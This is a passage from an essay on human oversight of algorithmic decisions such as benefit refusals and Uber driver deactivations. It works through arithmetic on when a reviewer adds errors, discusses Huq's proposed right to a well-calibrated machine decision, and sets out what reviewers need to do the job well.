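It is also unclear how much people value oversight. In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described loan decisions to 267 people, varying whether the decisions came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations and the chance to contest made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that oversight did. But in the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, even a brief human review closed the fairness gap. Those cases were mostly about courts, where people expect a judge, while many borrowers may not expect anyone in particular at a lender.

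Yurrita and colleagues studied the human decision-maker more closely in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025). They interviewed 21 people about the enforcement of public rules, then ran an experiment with 223. Participants' views depended on the decision-maker's profile, not on the type of model or the source of the data. The profile affected how much ability, goodwill and integrity the decision-maker seemed to have, but only ability and integrity accounted for its effect on perceived fairness. People apparently want a reviewer who knows the job and will do it properly, and kindness doesn't make up for the lack of either.

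### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer checks every refusal and reverses 30 of the wrong ones, but also 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 70 wrong refusals and 45 wrong approvals, so the number of errors has risen from 100 to 115.

She isn't reversing decisions at random. She reverses 30% of the wrong refusals and only 5% of the correct ones, so she is six times as likely to act when something is wrong. But there are nine times as many correct refusals for her to get wrong. If $w$ refusals are wrong and $c$ are correct, and she reverses a share $h$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the correct ones, errors fall only if

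$$h\,w > f\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{c}{w}.$$

Here the left side of the second inequality is 6 and the right side is 9. With worse software that gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, the right side would be 4, and the same reviewer would cut errors from 200 to 180. With better software that gets only 50 wrong, the right side would be 19, and she would raise errors from 50 to about 83. If a company keeps improving its software, a reviewer who once reduced errors may therefore start to increase them.

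Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. A wrongful refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful approval costs the public some money. If a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad, the review is worth having, because 30 wrongful refusals then outweigh 45 wrongful approvals. Many people would accept that weighting for a subsistence benefit or a dismissal. It is less obviously right for a driver who cheats passengers, because passengers are harmed if she mistakenly gets her account back.

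The agency could also review only the refusals that people contest. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people with wrong refusals complain, as do 100 of the 900 with correct ones. If the reviewer reverses the same shares as before, she corrects 18 errors and makes 5 new ones, which reduces the total from 100 to 87. She could also spend more time on each file. Reviewing all 1,000 files for three minutes each takes 50 hours, which would allow nearly 19 minutes for each of the 160 complaints.

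Having a person review a decision when someone complains works because people often know facts about their own case that the software doesn't have. It doesn't help those who don't complain. In Arkansas, only a small share of the people who lost home-care hours appealed. An agency could help by making it very easy to complain and by checking a random sample of cases in which nobody complains.

Reviewing a random sample would also expose faults in the software. If the reviewer finds that ten wrong refusals all come from the same misread form, the agency can correct the fault for everyone. But somebody has to collect her findings, and requiring her to sign each file doesn't ensure that anyone will.

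Some of her 45 apparent mistakes may also be deliberate. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a score for each offender's risk of reoffending. The judges were systematically lenient towards young offenders, although the young are more likely to reoffend. This leniency was an error when measured against the forecast, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame. A reviewer who grants a benefit to someone just outside the rules may also be using discretion deliberately, so an agency that wants to know how well she decides has to ask for her reasons.

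### Huq's alternative

Figures like these support the legal scholar Aziz Huq's case against a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for such a right. Humans might make fewer mistakes across the population. People might have an interest in taking part in the decision and receiving reasons for it. Machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual. They might also harm third parties.

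Huq thinks none of these justifies the right in general. The first justification depends on who makes fewer mistakes, which is often the machine. As for the others, human officials also decide by category, give thin reasons, and give people a poor hearing or none.

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right is broader than statistical calibration, which only requires forecast risks to match actual rates, and is meant to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination as well. Statistical calibration isn't enough by itself. If 2% of drivers commit fraud, software that gives every driver a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which drivers are more likely to commit it.

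Such a right could do more good than review. If the agency spent the reviewer's salary on better data and cut wrong refusals from 100 to 60, it would help 40 people without creating any new errors. Every later applicant would benefit too, including those who never complain.

But calibration is a property of groups. Suppose software gives each of 100 drivers a 90% chance of having committed fraud, and 90 of them are guilty. The software is perfectly calibrated, but if all 100 lose their accounts, ten of them are innocent. None of the ten could say the software violated her right to a well-calibrated decision. Each needs someone to look for the fact that distinguishes her from the 90 guilty drivers, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A better machine with more data might find that fact, but often the data doesn't exist until she tells her side.

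She would also find Huq's right hard to use. To show that the software is badly calibrated, she would need its forecasts for thousands of other drivers, the true outcomes and a statistician. Uber resisted telling two drivers even which factors had counted against them, although resisting cost it €4,000 a day. A union or a regulator could bring the case for her, and probably should, but that could take years. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026.

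Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human may be involved in a decision for reasons other than catching errors. She may take responsibility for the outcome, treat the person affected with dignity, justify the decision or slow the process down. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may therefore still be doing her job. But the three writers think laws too often require a human without specifying the purpose, which matters because someone meant to comfort people needs different training from someone meant to catch mistakes.

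This is a fair reply to Huq, but it doesn't show that the reviewers in Krakow served a purpose. Uber couldn't show that they caught errors, and their review did little to show the drivers respect, since the drivers never heard from them. They could take responsibility only if somebody could find out who they were and ask them why they had agreed.

Huq's proposal is also compatible with human review, because an agency can owe everyone well-tested software and still let people talk to someone who can reverse decisions about them. Testing and review compete for money, but the example above suggests how to divide it. Testing the software protects people who don't complain, and a reviewer's time is best spent on those who do.

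### What a reviewer needs

Uber treated unnecessary detours as possible fraud. Suppose its software flags a driver for taking 11 of them in a month. A reviewer who sees only a high fraud score has no basis for disagreeing with it. If she can open the trip records, she may notice that all 11 detours were near the same bridge. She still won't know why, so she phones the driver, who says the bridge was closed at night.

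The reviewer now has a fact she can check with the city, and the driver has had a hearing. The call also allows sympathy to affect the result. If the driver mentions that she has a child to feed and no other income, the reviewer may ring the city that afternoon instead of next week.

The reviewer can do this only if her employer gives her enough time. If she has to finish 60 cases an hour, she will not phone anybody, even if the law requires meaningful involvement. Regulators could ask employers for the hours worked and the number of cases reviewed, which would have exposed the 1.2-second reviews at once.

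She also needs the authority to restore the account herself, and no reason to fear using it. If her manager counts each reversal as a delay or asks her to defend it, but never questions approvals, she will learn to approve the software's decisions. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to punish reviewers for overruling the software, but a manager can discourage them without formally punishing them. One remedy is to require her to write a short reason for either decision, so that agreeing with the software takes as much effort as disagreeing.

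Hiding the software's verdict until she has read the file and formed a view may make her less likely to read 11 detours as fraud simply because of a score. This takes longer and may not be worth the time in simple cases, but it probably is when the decision is whether to close someone's account permanently.

An AI could collect the trip records, notice the bridge, check whether the city had closed it, and phone the driver in her own language at any hour. If it were allowed to restore accounts, it might clear more innocent drivers than a hurried employee would. European law would still require a human to decide before the account was closed permanently, and the driver might still want to tell her story to someone who could be ashamed of a wrong decision.

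Having a person talk to each driver whose account is permanently closed need not take much staff time. Uber argued that the fine was disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If one employee had spent an hour on each case, including a phone call, all 126 would have taken a little over three weeks.
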